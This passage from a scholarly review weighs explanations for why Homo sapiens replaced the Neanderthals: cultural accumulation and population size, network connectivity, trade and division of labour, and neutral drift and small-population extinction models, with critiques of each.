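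Later modellers have dropped one or another of Henrich's assumptions and still found, at least under some conditions, that larger or better connected populations build up more culture. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) are an exception. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, they defined a complex technique as one whose parts depend heavily on each other, and found that population size mattered much less under that definition. Henrich and colleagues object that population size still matters when learners copy the best expert, and that in the simulations where the effect disappears, copying errors are often so large that learners might as well be guessing.

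### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The strait is now about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, the simplest equipment of any people known at the time. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

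Henrich argues that the Tasmanians had lost much of what their ancestors knew. At Rocky Cape, excavators found one bone tool for every three stone tools in deposits 7,000 years old, one for every 15 in deposits 4,000 years old, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones were common until about 5,000 years ago but had disappeared across the island by 3,800 years ago, and Tasmanians later refused the fish that Europeans offered them. Their stone tools, which are easier to learn to make, got slightly better over the same period.

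About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania when Europeans arrived. Men and women learned different skills and children were not yet experts, so Henrich puts N at about 1,000, or 800 if older people had stopped learning. A population of that size would keep the easier skill in the table above and lose the harder one. But nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian skill, so the numbers only illustrate how the loss could have happened. Researchers have estimated both values in Tonga, where women were learning a weaving technique that had been lost after European contact. Islanders were reconstructing it from an old museum piece. According to Henrich and colleagues, the learners' skills followed a Gumbel distribution, and the estimates suggest that skills could plausibly be lost wherever the instructors were not good enough.

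Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave things up because they had no use for them. Seals and seabirds, for instance, were plentiful and may have been better food than fish in a cold climate. Henrich tests this by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and has similar food. The Fuegians hunted seals too, but they also had bows, nets, barbed fishing spears, sewn capes and good canoes. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they had never lost contact with the mainland. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two warm islands off northern Australia, had very little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting tools.

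Vaesen and colleagues dispute most of the losses. They accept that the Tasmanians stopped making only one artefact, the bone point, which was easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, all of which are harder to make. If Henrich's model were right, these should have disappeared first. Another archaeologist suggests that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished at all.

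Henrich answers that seal bones continue into the later layers but fish bones do not, and that an island people who never took up fishing would be just as puzzling. He also links the bone tools to clothing. Signs of wear on older finds suggest that people used some of them to make warm clothes, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met wore only wallaby skins tied over the shoulders. If so, the Tasmanians lost a whole craft when they lost a simple tool. This reasonably answers the objection about bone points, but it does not explain why the baskets and canoes survived. When Henrich and colleagues replied to the critique, they left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that the theory does not depend on one example. They are right about that, but Tasmania is weaker evidence for the theory than its fame suggests.

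### Toolkits and population size

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten societies of fishers and farmers in Oceania and found that larger populations had more complex toolkits. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports the same pattern among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Two found an effect of population size, and the other six did not. In four of the six, only environmental risk had an effect, with more complex toolkits where food was less reliable. Environmental risk could also explain why some small populations maintain very complex technology, an older objection that *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* traces to Read. People in larger societies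 also specialise, so a carpenter can spend a lifetime on a few difficult techniques. Neither of the two studies that found an effect of population size took specialisation into account.

Henrich and colleagues call the count unfair. They say that several of the negative studies reuse much the same data, that one contains no test at all, and that the critics leave out eight favourable studies of languages, cities, archaeological sites and other apes. Their main complaint is that the negative studies counted the wrong people. N in Henrich's model is the number of people who can learn from each other, which may be far more than a census of one group would find. A hunter who trades with the next valley, for example, can copy its arrows. One dataset from western North America treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations, although Shoshone groups married each other, raided together and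 met for yearly rituals, so their members could learn from people outside their own group.

The census figures are also doubtful. When Henrich and colleagues compared the figures for 15 Californian groups with an older survey that used only well-founded counts, only one matched. For the North Foothills Yokuts, the dataset gave 360 people and the survey 3,900. Errors that large could easily hide a real effect.

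These are good reasons to discount the negative results, but a bad measurement isn't evidence for the theory. If only the number of people in contact matters, and nobody can say what that number was, almost any result can be made to fit. The negative results also come mostly from hunter-gatherers, while Kline and Boyd studied fishers who farmed, and Collard's sample, according to Henrich and colleagues, includes populations ranging from a few thousand to tens of millions. The evidence for the theory is therefore weakest for hunter-gatherers in small groups, which is how Neanderthals and early Homo sapiens lived.

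### Did numbers rise before technology improved?

Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas applied the idea to early Homo sapiens in 2009. They wanted to know why the technology of the Upper Palaeolithic, the period of blades, bone tools and ornaments, appeared at different times in different parts of the world. In their simulations, people lived in regional groups and sometimes moved between them. Learners first copied a parent and could then copy someone else, and more skilled people attracted more learners. Skill built up when each region had more people, and when people moved between groups more.

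Powell, Shennan and Thomas then used mitochondrial DNA to estimate when each region reached the population density that Europe had at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, and checked whether similar technology appeared there at about that time. It did in some regions, but the match was poor in much of Asia.

If they are right, the simple tools of early Homo sapiens in Africa are no longer a puzzle. Klein described the population as very sparse, which would have kept its tools simple however clever its members were. The tools could have improved later without any change in the brain.

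The order of events is uncertain, however. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer estimates, based on many parts of the genome, in which the African population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when the new technology appeared there. The same estimates put Europe's population at a low point when the Upper Palaeolithic began there. Henrich and colleagues reply that DNA is a poor guide to the number of people who could learn from each other. Movement between groups gives everyone more experts to copy, but it also lowers genetic diversity, which makes the population look smaller. The reply is sound, but it also weakens the original study by Powell, Shennan and Thomas, which relied on similar genetic estimates. They tried to limit the problem by trusting only regions where there was evidence that groups had mixed.

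### Experiments on group size

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) ran a laboratory experiment that varied how many people each learner could learn from. They showed groups of different sizes how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex one that earned more but was easier to get wrong. The small groups were much more likely to fall back on the simple tool, and once they did, they never recovered the complex one. Henrich proposed this kind of loss for Tasmania.

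Henrich and colleagues list other experiments, with tasks such as tying knots and solving jigsaw puzzles, in which larger groups also did better. Participants could see how well others had done and choose whom to copy. They seldom all copied the best performer, yet group size still made a difference, which is further evidence that the model does not need its least realistic assumption. One experiment showed no link with group size, which Henrich and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task.

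*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reported the opposite result from an experiment with paper planes. Planes flew further over successive laboratory generations when each participant had one earlier plane-maker to learn from, but not when participants had two or four. Those with one improved about as much as people who worked alone, so they may have gained more from trial and error than from copying. An exploratory analysis suggested that several designs at once overloaded participants' working memory, which made it harder for them to choose the best one to copy.

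Most of these experiments support this explanation's central claim, that people with equal minds can end up with unequal technology solely because their populations differ in size. They cannot show that this happened in Ice Age Europe. In *Reply to Henrich et al*, the critics Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) say they never rejected the influence of population size on culture outright, only its use to explain the archaeological record.

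### Better learners, or more people to learn from

People who credit Homo sapiens with better social learning sometimes mean that our species inherited a better ability to learn from others, for example by copying more accurately, which is a form of superior cognition. Henrich instead assumed that Neanderthals had equal abilities, and suggested that they may have had simpler technology because they lived in smaller or less sociable groups.

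The two claims are easy to confuse because they can have the same results. In the model, inherited ability affects α and β, while population affects N. The 300 learners lose 0.72 units of skill per generation when α is 7. If they were born better at copying, so that α fell to 6, they would gain 0.28 units per generation. They would gain the same amount if their abilities stayed the same but they came into contact with about 515 more learners, and an archaeologist could not tell from their tools which had happened.

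Uniform copying is not always an advantage. If learners all take the same lesson from an expert, the variation among them (β) is small and few of them surpass the expert. Slimak thinks that Homo sapiens worked to a pattern while Neanderthals made each tool individually. If he is right, and if the variety came from how Neanderthals learned, then under this model it could have helped them improve.

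The toolkit comparisons and the experiments cannot settle whether Neanderthals were worse at learning, because all their subjects were Homo sapiens. The available evidence on inherited ability is indirect. Henrich and colleagues cite studies in which both human infants and chimpanzees prefer to copy successful individuals. If both species inherited this preference from a common ancestor, Neanderthals almost certainly had it too. But they may have copied less accurately. And if they had less working memory, as Wynn and Coolidge propose, the paper-plane experiment suggests they might have gained less from having more people to copy.

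Population size may also have affected the evolution of learning itself. Henrich and colleagues describe a simulation that starts with a small population in which individuals learn little from each other. As culture builds up, natural selection favours individuals who rely more on social learning and are better at choosing experts outside the family. Two lineages that lived apart for half a million years, one larger than the other, could have come to differ in this way. The larger lineage would then have had an advantage in both numbers and cognition, but nobody has shown that this happened.

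### From better tools to replacement

Accumulated culture can explain the replacement only if Homo sapiens brought better techniques to Europe and those techniques changed birth and death rates enough to affect the outcome. Klein thinks Homo sapiens did bring better techniques, but Wynn and Coolidge disagree. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki have modelled the effect on births and deaths as competition between two populations.

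Culture is also an awkward explanation for replacement because rivals can copy it. Neanderthals could have acquired Homo sapiens brains only through interbreeding, but if they learned equally well, they could have picked up new techniques from any newcomers they met. In Henrich's model, contact would have given them more experts and a larger N, so a long period of close contact should have narrowed the gap. The explanation works better if the two populations seldom met, or met as enemies, and the short regional overlaps are consistent with either.

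Small numbers were a problem for the newcomers too. A small group could arrive with techniques developed by a much larger population elsewhere, and these would have been enough for a while. But the people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň belonged to a population of only hundreds per generation. Without contact with other groups, a population that small would have begun to lose any skill as hard to copy as the α = 7 example. This population did die out, but cold or bad luck could have killed so small a population regardless of its skills.

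## The case for larger and better connected groups

Some researchers think Homo sapiens replaced the Neanderthals because its groups were larger and better connected, meaning that people, information and goods moved more readily between them. For a population of a few hundred people, dying out is a more urgent danger than losing skills. One hard winter can kill most or all of a group, and the loss is permanent if no other group lives near enough to help any survivors or resettle the territory.

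A group can have an advantage that does not belong to any individual member. In *Networks and Neanderthals*, the palaeontologist Nicholas Longrich compares this to Microsoft's failure to displace Apple's iPod and iPhone. Both companies hired very clever people, and differences between the engineers' skulls would not explain the result. Longrich thinks the difference lay in how the engineers worked together, which he calls an emergent property, meaning one that comes from interactions between the parts.

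The number of possible pairs in a group of n people is n(n − 1)/2, so a band of 20 has 190 possible links and a band of 60 has 1,770. (Longrich calls this growth exponential, but it is closer to the square of the group's size, so tripling the group gives about nine times the links.) If the 60 people instead live in three bands of 20 that never meet, only 570 links remain. News can't travel along the other 1,200, even though there are as many people as before and they are just as clever. People use only some of their possible links, but they can't use any that distance or hostility has cut.

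Exchange ties, a division of labour and shared refuges are group-level infrastructure, meaning arrangements that belong to a group or network rather than to one person.

### Help in a bad year

St-Cyr-Leroux (2026) reports in *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?* that the anthropologist Ariane Burke of the Université de Montréal regards ties between groups as a safety net. People use these ties to learn where the herds have gone, find partners, and get temporary access to another group's territory in a crisis.

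A tie between two groups could make food shortages much rarer. Suppose a group needs 100 units of food a year. It finds 130 in a good year and 70 in a bad one, and one year in five is bad. On its own, the group goes short in 20% of years. Now suppose two such groups share their food and their bad years are independent. When one has a bad year and the other a good one, they have 200 units between them, which is just enough. They go short only when both have a bad year, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of years.

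If the same cold spell ruins the year for both groups, they have 140 units between them and both go hungry. Two groups whose bad years always coincide go short as often as one group alone.

| Arrangement | Years with a shortage | Chance of a shortage within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One group alone | 20% | 89% |
| Two groups, independent bad years | 4% | 34% |
| Two groups, bad years partly coincide (correlation 0.5) | 12% | 72% |
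| Two groups, bad years always coincide | 20% | 89% |

Each group finds an average of 118 units a year in every row, so the benefit comes entirely from the tie between them. The best partner is therefore a group far enough away to have different weather, but that group is also the hardest to visit. A network that covers a few neighbouring valleys would help when the reindeer change their route but would do little in a cold phase that affects half a continent.

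In a crisis that large, people have to leave. Hublin and Roebroeks (2009) argue that the evidence fits northern Neanderthals dying out where they were better than it fits the general assumption among archaeologists, that they retreated to refuges in the south when the climate worsened and returned when it improved. If the northern groups did die out locally, they may have had no allies in the south to go to, or they may have had allies and left too late. Local extinction does not by itself show that Neanderthals had weak networks, since the Homo sapiens of Ranis also died out.

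Small groups also need other groups to find partners for their children. If four children in a band reach adulthood at about the same time, the chance that all four are of the same sex is one in eight. Even if they are not, they may be siblings or cousins. If two bands have eight such children between them, the chance that all are of the same sex falls to one in 128. Marriages between bands also give people relatives in another territory to turn to in a bad year.

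### Division of labour

A group can also spread its risks by having its members do different work. Among recent hunter-gatherers, men typically hunt, while women and children gather plants and other foods. Kuhn and Stiner (2006) argue in *What's a mother to do?* that these complementary roles did not appear in Eurasia until the Upper Palaeolithic began. In their view, earlier people there, including Neanderthals, relied on a narrower range of foods, and women and men kept much the same schedules and ranged over much the same ground.

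A failed hunt and a poor berry season happen independently, so a group that both hunts and gathers is protected against food shortages in much the same way as two groups that share food. Who did the hunting may also have affected births directly. If Neanderthal women helped to hunt large animals at close range, some of them would have died doing it, and in a small population the death of a woman reduces future births more than the death of a man.

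According to Bower's *Stone Age Role Revolution*, Kuhn and Stiner attribute the difference to an accident of geography rather than to better minds. Homo sapiens evolved in the African tropics, where there was plenty to gather, while Neanderthals evolved in Europe and Asia, where large animals were abundant.

Archaeologists can't tell from a bone or a stone tool whether a man or a woman used it, so Kuhn and Stiner have to infer how the sexes divided the work from the range of foods people ate. That range may have been wider than they suppose. Longrich lists rabbits, birds, seeds and shellfish among the foods Neanderthals collected. If they ate these foods regularly, some members of the group may well have specialised in getting them.

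### Specialisation and trade

In 2005, the economists Richard Horan, Erwin Bulte and Jason Shogren extended the argument to exchange between families. The Economist's *Homo economicus?* (2005) summarises their thesis that Homo sapiens displaced the Neanderthals because it specialised and traded. In their model, two species compete for the same food, and without trade the one that is biologically less efficient, for example at hunting, dies out. If Homo sapiens divides its labour and trades, its best hunters can spend all their time hunting while others make what the hunters need, so the same people get more food. With this advantage, Homo sapiens could win even if it was the biologically less efficient species.

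The model therefore shows that, in principle, one population can replace another whose members are individually better at getting food. It does not show that this happened or explain why Neanderthals would not have traded too.

Horan, Bulte and Shogren (2008), in *Coevolution of human speech and trade*, offer an answer. Suppose a person who works alone gets Y units of food. Someone who specialises has to look for a trading partner, at a cost of T in time and effort. If the other person agrees to trade, the specialist gains Z and ends up with Y + Z − T. If not, the specialist has too much of one thing, worth only a fraction κ of Y, and ends up with κY − T. Let σ be the chance that the person he meets will trade. Then specialising is worthwhile only if

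σ > (T + (1 − κ)Y) / (Z + (1 − κ)Y)

With the illustrative values Y = 10, Z = 4, κ = 0.8 and T = 1, the threshold is one half. If 60% of people already trade, a specialist can expect 10.6 units and a loner gets 10, so more people start trading. If only 40% trade, a specialist can expect 9.4, so traders stop trading. Two populations of identical people can therefore end up with everybody trading and getting 13 units in one, and nobody trading and everybody getting 10 in the other.

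People find trading partners faster where the population is dense. If the cost of searching rises from 1 to 3, trade is worthwhile only when more than 83% of people already do it, and at a cost of 4 or more it is never worthwhile. Horan and colleagues think trade was relatively likely to emerge among Homo sapiens because the African climate supported fairly dense populations. Neanderthals could have been just as capable of trading but too thinly spread to start.

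The timing is a problem for the trade argument. Horan and colleagues cite some evidence that early modern humans had trading networks by at least 130,000 years ago. If trade gave Homo sapiens a decisive advantage, it took a very long time to have any effect, and it did not secure the Levant for them. Early trade may have been too limited to matter, but then the advantage must have come from whatever made it grow.

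### Numbers in conflict

Larger groups may also have won more fights. Longrich estimates that a typical Neanderthal band had about 20 members, based on DNA from a single cave in Siberia. Recent hunter-gatherers live in bands of 10 to 60, which belong to loose tribes of a thousand people or more. Neanderthals were stronger, and Longrich allows that the average Neanderthal may have been the better fighter. But if a quarter of each band could fight, a band of 20 would have five fighters and a band of 60 would have fifteen. If each side lost three in a clash, the small band would have two fighters left and the large one twelve. The larger group could lose several such clashes and still keep its territory.

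A band of 60 needs three times as much food as a band of 20 and uses up the food nearby sooner, which limits how long so many people can stay together. How quickly neighbouring bands come to help may decide a fight, and that depends more on the connections between bands than on the size of any one band.

Nobody has found the remains of a battle between the two populations, and in some regions they may never have met. Shara Bailey of New York University told Live Science that the matter will stay open to interpretation until someone finds a Neanderthal and a modern human frozen in "a locked embrace". Longrich relies partly on his claim that Neanderthals never won back territory they had lost, but their later presence in the Levant may be a counterexample.

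### Mapping habitats and the links between them

All of these mechanisms could have operated, but that is not evidence that Homo sapiens in Europe had the better network. In *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in the geography of the two populations. MIS 3, or Marine Isotope Stage 3, is a part of the last ice age in which the climate swung between colder phases (stadials) and warmer ones (interstadials). The study covers 60,000 to 35,000 years ago.

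Ecologists use species distribution models to predict where an animal could live, based on where people have seen it. Burke and colleagues used archaeological sites in place of sightings and combined them with data on geography and how much the climate varied. They built four models of suitable habitat, two for Neanderthals and two for the makers of the Aurignacian, with one model of each pair covering cold phases and the other warm phases.

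They used these maps to pick out core regions, which had to be large and productive enough to support a stable population and had to have links to other such regions. Burke estimated how much land people needed from records of better-documented hunter-gatherers, among whom a local group of 25 to 50 people typically uses about 2,500 square kilometres a year. That is one or two people per 100 square kilometres, so 500 people would need between 25,000 and 50,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sicily to that of Slovakia.

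Both species still had good habitat somewhere in Europe in every phase, although its location shifted with the climate. Burke and colleagues conclude that climate stress alone did not end the Neanderthals, who had survived earlier glacial periods. Rapid and unpredictable changes seem to have affected people more than low temperatures did. *Anatomically modern human dispersals into Europe during MIS 3* (Paquin, Albouy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier modelling study by members of the same team, had also found climate variability to be a key factor for Homo sapiens.

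Homo sapiens had relatively more suitable habitat in warm phases, and its core regions were better connected than those of the Neanderthals. The Neanderthal regions formed a western and an eastern cluster, with long distances between them. Links were weakest in central and eastern Europe and stronger in Iberia. Southern Iberia had its own core region, from which Neanderthals could have spread again when the climate improved.

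These maps suggest that competition for land was limited. According to ScienceAlert, the regions best suited to each species overlapped by at most 5% at any one time. But in western Europe the overlap included some of the Neanderthals' core regions, so newcomers could have done harm there out of proportion to the land they occupied. Burke and colleagues therefore suggest that Homo sapiens played a more active part in the Neanderthals' disappearance in the west. They think Neanderthals in the Balkans and southern Italy were more vulnerable to bad luck, small numbers and absorption through interbreeding.

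The study maps possible links between habitats, not actual social ties. People in good regions that lay close together could visit each other easily, but they may have been enemies. Neanderthals could also have maintained ties across long gaps between habitats. Burke accepts that the movement of materials shows Neanderthals had contact between regions, and Archaeology Magazine's *Genomes of Europe’s Last Neanderthals Analyzed* reports DNA evidence of interconnected communities.

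The method has other weaknesses. The figure of 2,500 square kilometres comes from our own species, and Neanderthals may have ranged over more land or less. Archaeologists assign most sites to a species by the tools found there, which proved unreliable at Ranis. A distribution model is also based on where people lived, which may be only part of where they could have lived. If Neanderthals were already disappearing from a region for some other reason, they would have left few sites there. The model could then wrongly classify the region as poor habitat, and the weak links it shows would be a result of the decline rather than its cause.

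The study's models show that a difference in connectivity could have arisen from where each species lived. ScienceAlert presents the study as an argument that better brains did not decide the outcome, but the models include no measure of cognition, so they can't rule out a decisive cognitive advantage.

### Which came first, numbers or networks?

Well-connected groups lose fewer people in bad years, so their population grows. A growing population also fills the gaps between groups, which makes contact easier. In the trade model, trade brings in more food, more food raises the birth rate, and a denser population finds trading partners more easily. This feedback could turn a small initial difference in either numbers or contact into a large difference in both.

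The habitat maps can't separate the effect of larger numbers from that of better links between groups. More suitable land supports more people and also tends to leave smaller gaps between core regions, so Homo sapiens might have had both advantages for the same geographical reason. Simulations can vary the two separately, and those in *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* tie the outcome to links between bands as well as to climate.

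The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň are a useful test because they were connected but few in number. The two sites shared relatives, yet the whole population died out. Wide ties are evidently not enough to save a population that small. It may have had no outsiders to turn to for help, and bad years may have hit all its groups at the same time.

This explanation accounts for such failures better than superior cognition does. A pioneer group leaves most of its network behind, so the first people to enter a region should often die out, and later arrivals with neighbours nearby should do better. Pioneers would have brought any inherited mental ability with them. However, pioneers of any species are few and vulnerable, so their failure is only weak evidence that networks made the difference.

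### Could better networks have been inherited?

Wider networks would support the case for superior cognition if Neanderthals lacked the mental ability to maintain them. A person who helps a distant group this year has to remember the favour and expect a return that may be years away. *The Role of Episodic Memory and Autonoetic Thought in Upper Paleolithic Life* applies similar reasoning to Kuhn and Stiner's division of labour, proposing that better working memory let people relive past events and imagine themselves in future ones, and that this ability may have led them to divide work by age and sex. The anthropologist Ian Tattersall suggested to Horan and colleagues that modern social and economic behaviour reflects an underlying capacity that Neanderthals lacked.

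Trade networks could also have helped to create an inherited advantage in speech. In the 2008 model, trade makes better speech worth its biological drawbacks, such as a lower larynx and a greater risk of choking, and better speech makes trade easier. A population that was denser to begin with could therefore have ended up with this advantage. Horan and colleagues admit that Neanderthals' vocal abilities are still in dispute.

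Burke has also argued that social life shaped mental skills. Archaeology Wiki describes her view that Neanderthals found their way by landmarks, which works well in a small area, and that Homo sapiens had more extensive networks. According to Smithsonian Magazine, she thinks late Neanderthals in western Europe may have been shifting to a similar social organisation while Homo sapiens were closing in, but too late to survive. If so, they had the capacity for that kind of organisation.

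Groups of Homo sapiens have varied greatly in how much contact they had with outsiders. The Fuegians had outside contacts and the Tasmanians had none, and an inherited difference isn't needed to explain that. A similar gap between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens would not require an inherited difference either, although it would not rule one out.

Even an inherited difference might have had nothing to do with intelligence. Homo sapiens could have been more tolerant of strangers by temperament. Or the cause could have been physical. Longrich, like Klein, points to the Neanderthals' heavier bodies, and adds that they may have eaten mostly meat, which takes more land to supply. The same territory would then have supported fewer Neanderthals, living further apart, regardless of their intelligence or temperament.

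## The case that no advantage was needed

Neanderthals might have disappeared even if Homo sapiens had no advantage over them in intelligence, technology or social ties. If two populations compete for the same land on equal terms, random changes in their numbers, which biologists call drift, will eventually eliminate one of them.

### How chance decides a takeover

Suppose Europe has room for 100 bands. Now and then a band dies out, and an offshoot of one of the other 99, picked at random, takes over the empty territory. This model is neutral, meaning that a band's species doesn't affect its chances of dying out or spreading. A species' probability of eventually taking over the whole continent therefore equals its initial share of the bands.

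To see why, suppose 90 of 100 bands are Homo sapiens and 10 are Neanderthal. Homo sapiens gains a territory when a Neanderthal band dies (10 chances in 100) and a Homo sapiens band refills its land (90 in 99). It loses one when a Homo sapiens band dies (90 in 100) and a Neanderthal band refills its land (10 in 99). Both chances are one in 11, so the average share of Homo sapiens over many repetitions stays at 90%. But each repetition ends with one population holding everything, so the average can stay at 90% only if Homo sapiens wins 90% of the time. If each population starts with 50 bands, each wins half the time.

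If neither group had an advantage, the probability that Homo sapiens would replace the Neanderthals would equal their starting share of the bands. A few newcomers would therefore be very unlikely to take over: one Homo sapiens band among 99 Neanderthal bands would have a 1% chance. Chance alone can explain the replacement only if Homo sapiens arrived in large numbers or kept arriving.

### Repeated migration from Africa

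Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, assume that Homo sapiens kept arriving from Africa. Their model has two regions, each with a fixed number of bands. One region, Africa, starts with only Homo sapiens, and the other, Europe and the Levant, starts with only Neanderthals. At each step one band dies out at random, and either a copy of another band in the region or a migrant band takes its place. The two species don't interbreed, and neither competes better than the other.

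If bands migrate only out of Africa, the Neanderthals are certain to disappear. Whenever Homo sapiens dies out in Europe, another band eventually arrives, but once the last Neanderthals die out, no more can arrive. This is true however rare the migrants are and however many Neanderthals there are at the start.

Most migrant bands still fail. With 100 bands in Europe, a migrant band has a one in 100 chance of getting a territory, and its descendants then have about a one in 100 chance of replacing all the other bands. So only about one migrant band in 10,000 succeeds. The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň, who left no descendants, would be typical migrants.

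Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate into Africa. They assume that Africa had at least as many people as Europe. In the model, a larger population sends out more migrants, and those migrants enter a smaller population, which is easier to take over. The odds that Homo sapiens wins therefore rise roughly with the square of the ratio between the two population sizes. If Africa has twice as many bands, Homo sapiens wins about four times out of five. If it has ten times as many, Neanderthals have an even chance only if each of their bands is 100 times as likely to send out migrants.

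To compare the model with the archaeological record, Kolodny and Feldman assumed that the two species coexisted for 12,000 years. With 5,000 people living in bands of 50, they found that drift alone could explain the replacement if each territory changed hands at least once in about 500 years. Most estimates of the overlap in Europe are shorter than 12,000 years. If their result is scaled to a 5,000-year overlap, each territory would have to change hands about every 200 years, which is still plausible.

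The 12,000 years cover only the period when each species made up a sizeable part of the population. They leave out the wait for a successful migration, which can be very long. In the simulations, a migrant band arrived every ten steps, and with 100 bands in Europe a takeover needs roughly 100,000 steps. If each territory changes hands every 500 years, that is about half a million years, which is further back than the oldest known evidence of Homo sapiens outside Africa. More frequent migration or faster turnover would shorten the wait, but nobody knows either rate.

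A small advantage on either side would hardly affect the outcome, because chance outweighs small differences when populations are small. Neanderthals could have been slightly better adapted to Europe and still have been replaced. Kolodny and Feldman estimate that chance outweighs an advantage of up to about 0.01%, or perhaps as much as 1% where the groups in contact numbered only hundreds or thousands.

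Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the art and complex tools of the Upper Palaeolithic resulted from the expansion rather than causing it. New surroundings and contact with unfamiliar techniques could have prompted inventions without any change in people's abilities. In support, they point out that the full set of novelties appeared in Siberia, East Asia and Australia only 10,000 to 20,000 years later, so people had spread there without it.

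### Whether drift is fast enough

Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, think drift is too slow to explain the replacement. They simulated 100 bands in a line, with 50 Neanderthal bands at one end and 50 Homo sapiens bands at the other, so territory could pass from one species to the other only at the border. Replacement by drift alone took about 2,500 times the average life of a band. For it to finish within 10,000 years, bands would have to last only four years on average, which is too short a time to raise a child. If Homo sapiens won 55% of the contests for empty territory at the border, replacement was five times as fast, so bands could last 20 years on average.

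Kolodny and Feldman had also tried putting the bands in a line, but they assumed that Homo sapiens spread along ten separate routes at once, each with 10 to 50 bands. This assumption greatly affects the speed.

| Simulation of drift | Bands in each line | Times each territory changed hands | Average life of a band if replacement took 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolodny and Feldman | 10 | 28 | 360 years |
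| Kolodny and Feldman | 30 | 250 | 40 years |
| Kolodny and Feldman | 50 | 694 | 14 years |
| Shultz and colleagues | 100 | 2,500 | 4 years |

Kolodny and Feldman admit that their choice of ten routes was somewhat arbitrary. Drift is fast enough if Europe held few bands or Homo sapiens advanced on many fronts, but much too slow if Europe held many bands and Homo sapiens advanced on a single front.

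### Small populations without competitors

Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, tested whether Neanderthals could have died out without Homo sapiens. They used VORTEX, a program that conservation biologists use to estimate the extinction risk of endangered animals. It simulates each individual's mating, breeding and death year by year. They used birth rates from recent hunter-gatherers and a closely matching pattern of deaths, so the simulated Neanderthals were no worse at surviving than Homo sapiens. The populations started with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people. They ran each setting ten times, simulating 10,000 years per run.

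Children of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful mutation, and in the model more of them die as infants. With as many harmful mutations as living people carry, inbreeding alone put only the population of 50 at risk, meaning that the population died out in at least one of the ten runs.

The difficulty of finding mates mattered much more. Ecologists call it an Allee effect when a population grows more slowly because it is small or sparse. Vaesen and colleagues describe it with the formula E = p × N/(N + A), where E is the share of women who give birth in a year, N is the population size, and A is the strength of the effect. The share who would give birth if mates were easy to find, p, is one third, or one birth per woman every three years.

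In simulated populations that started with 1,000 people, at least one of ten runs ended in extinction when the interval between births was 3.6 years, and all ten did when it was about four years. Between those intervals, the outcome depended on random variation in births, deaths and the sex ratio. The intervals that led to extinction were similar at every starting size, and all fell within the 2.3 to 5.4 years found among recent hunter-gatherers. Adding inbreeding raised the risk of extinction for the smallest populations but made no difference for populations of 500.

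These results show how little it would take to end a population that barely replaces itself, but not that Neanderthals had this much trouble finding mates, because nobody has measured A for them. If Neanderthals were numerous, the effect would have to be implausibly strong. Estimates of their numbers range from 5,000 to 70,000, and in a simpler version of the model, a population of 70,000 dies out when births are 3.84 years apart. The formula gives that interval only if A is nearly 20,000, which would leave women in a population of 1,000 with one birth every 60 years. The explanation therefore works only if Neanderthals were very few or lived in small groups cut off from each other.

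A small rise in infant deaths could have driven the Neanderthals to extinction. *Living on the edge* (2019), by Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues, models Neanderthal births and deaths. In the model, a fall in infant survival of less than 1.5% led to extinction within 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4% led to extinction in 10,000 years. If a new disease had cut infant survival by 10%, Neanderthals would have disappeared much faster than the archaeological record suggests.

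Genetic estimates suggest that Neanderthals survived with a small population for more than 350,000 years, which is odd if small numbers were so dangerous. Vaesen and colleagues answer that bad luck rarely strikes every group at once, so a scattered population can survive many local losses before it dies out. But their extinction soon after Homo sapiens arrived would then be an unlikely coincidence. If Neanderthals were equally likely to die out at any time in those 350,000 years, the chance of it happening in the 5,000 years after Homo sapiens arrived would be about one in 70.

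Vaesen and colleagues suggest that Homo sapiens contributed to the extinction without being better competitors. Newcomers who settled between Neanderthal groups would have made it harder for Neanderthals to find mates in one another's groups. This explains the timing of the extinction better than an account that leaves Homo sapiens out.

### Dilution by interbreeding

Neanderthals could also have disappeared by absorption. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, calculate how long this would take. They imagine many Neanderthal tribes of constant size, in which everyone starts with two Neanderthal copies of a given gene. The same cycle then repeats:

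1. A few Homo sapiens join the tribe and take the places of an equal number of its members. Their share of the adults of breeding age is χ.
2. They have children with the Neanderthals, and within about 50 years their copies of the gene have spread through the tribe.
3. More immigrants arrive, 50 to 150 years after the last ones.

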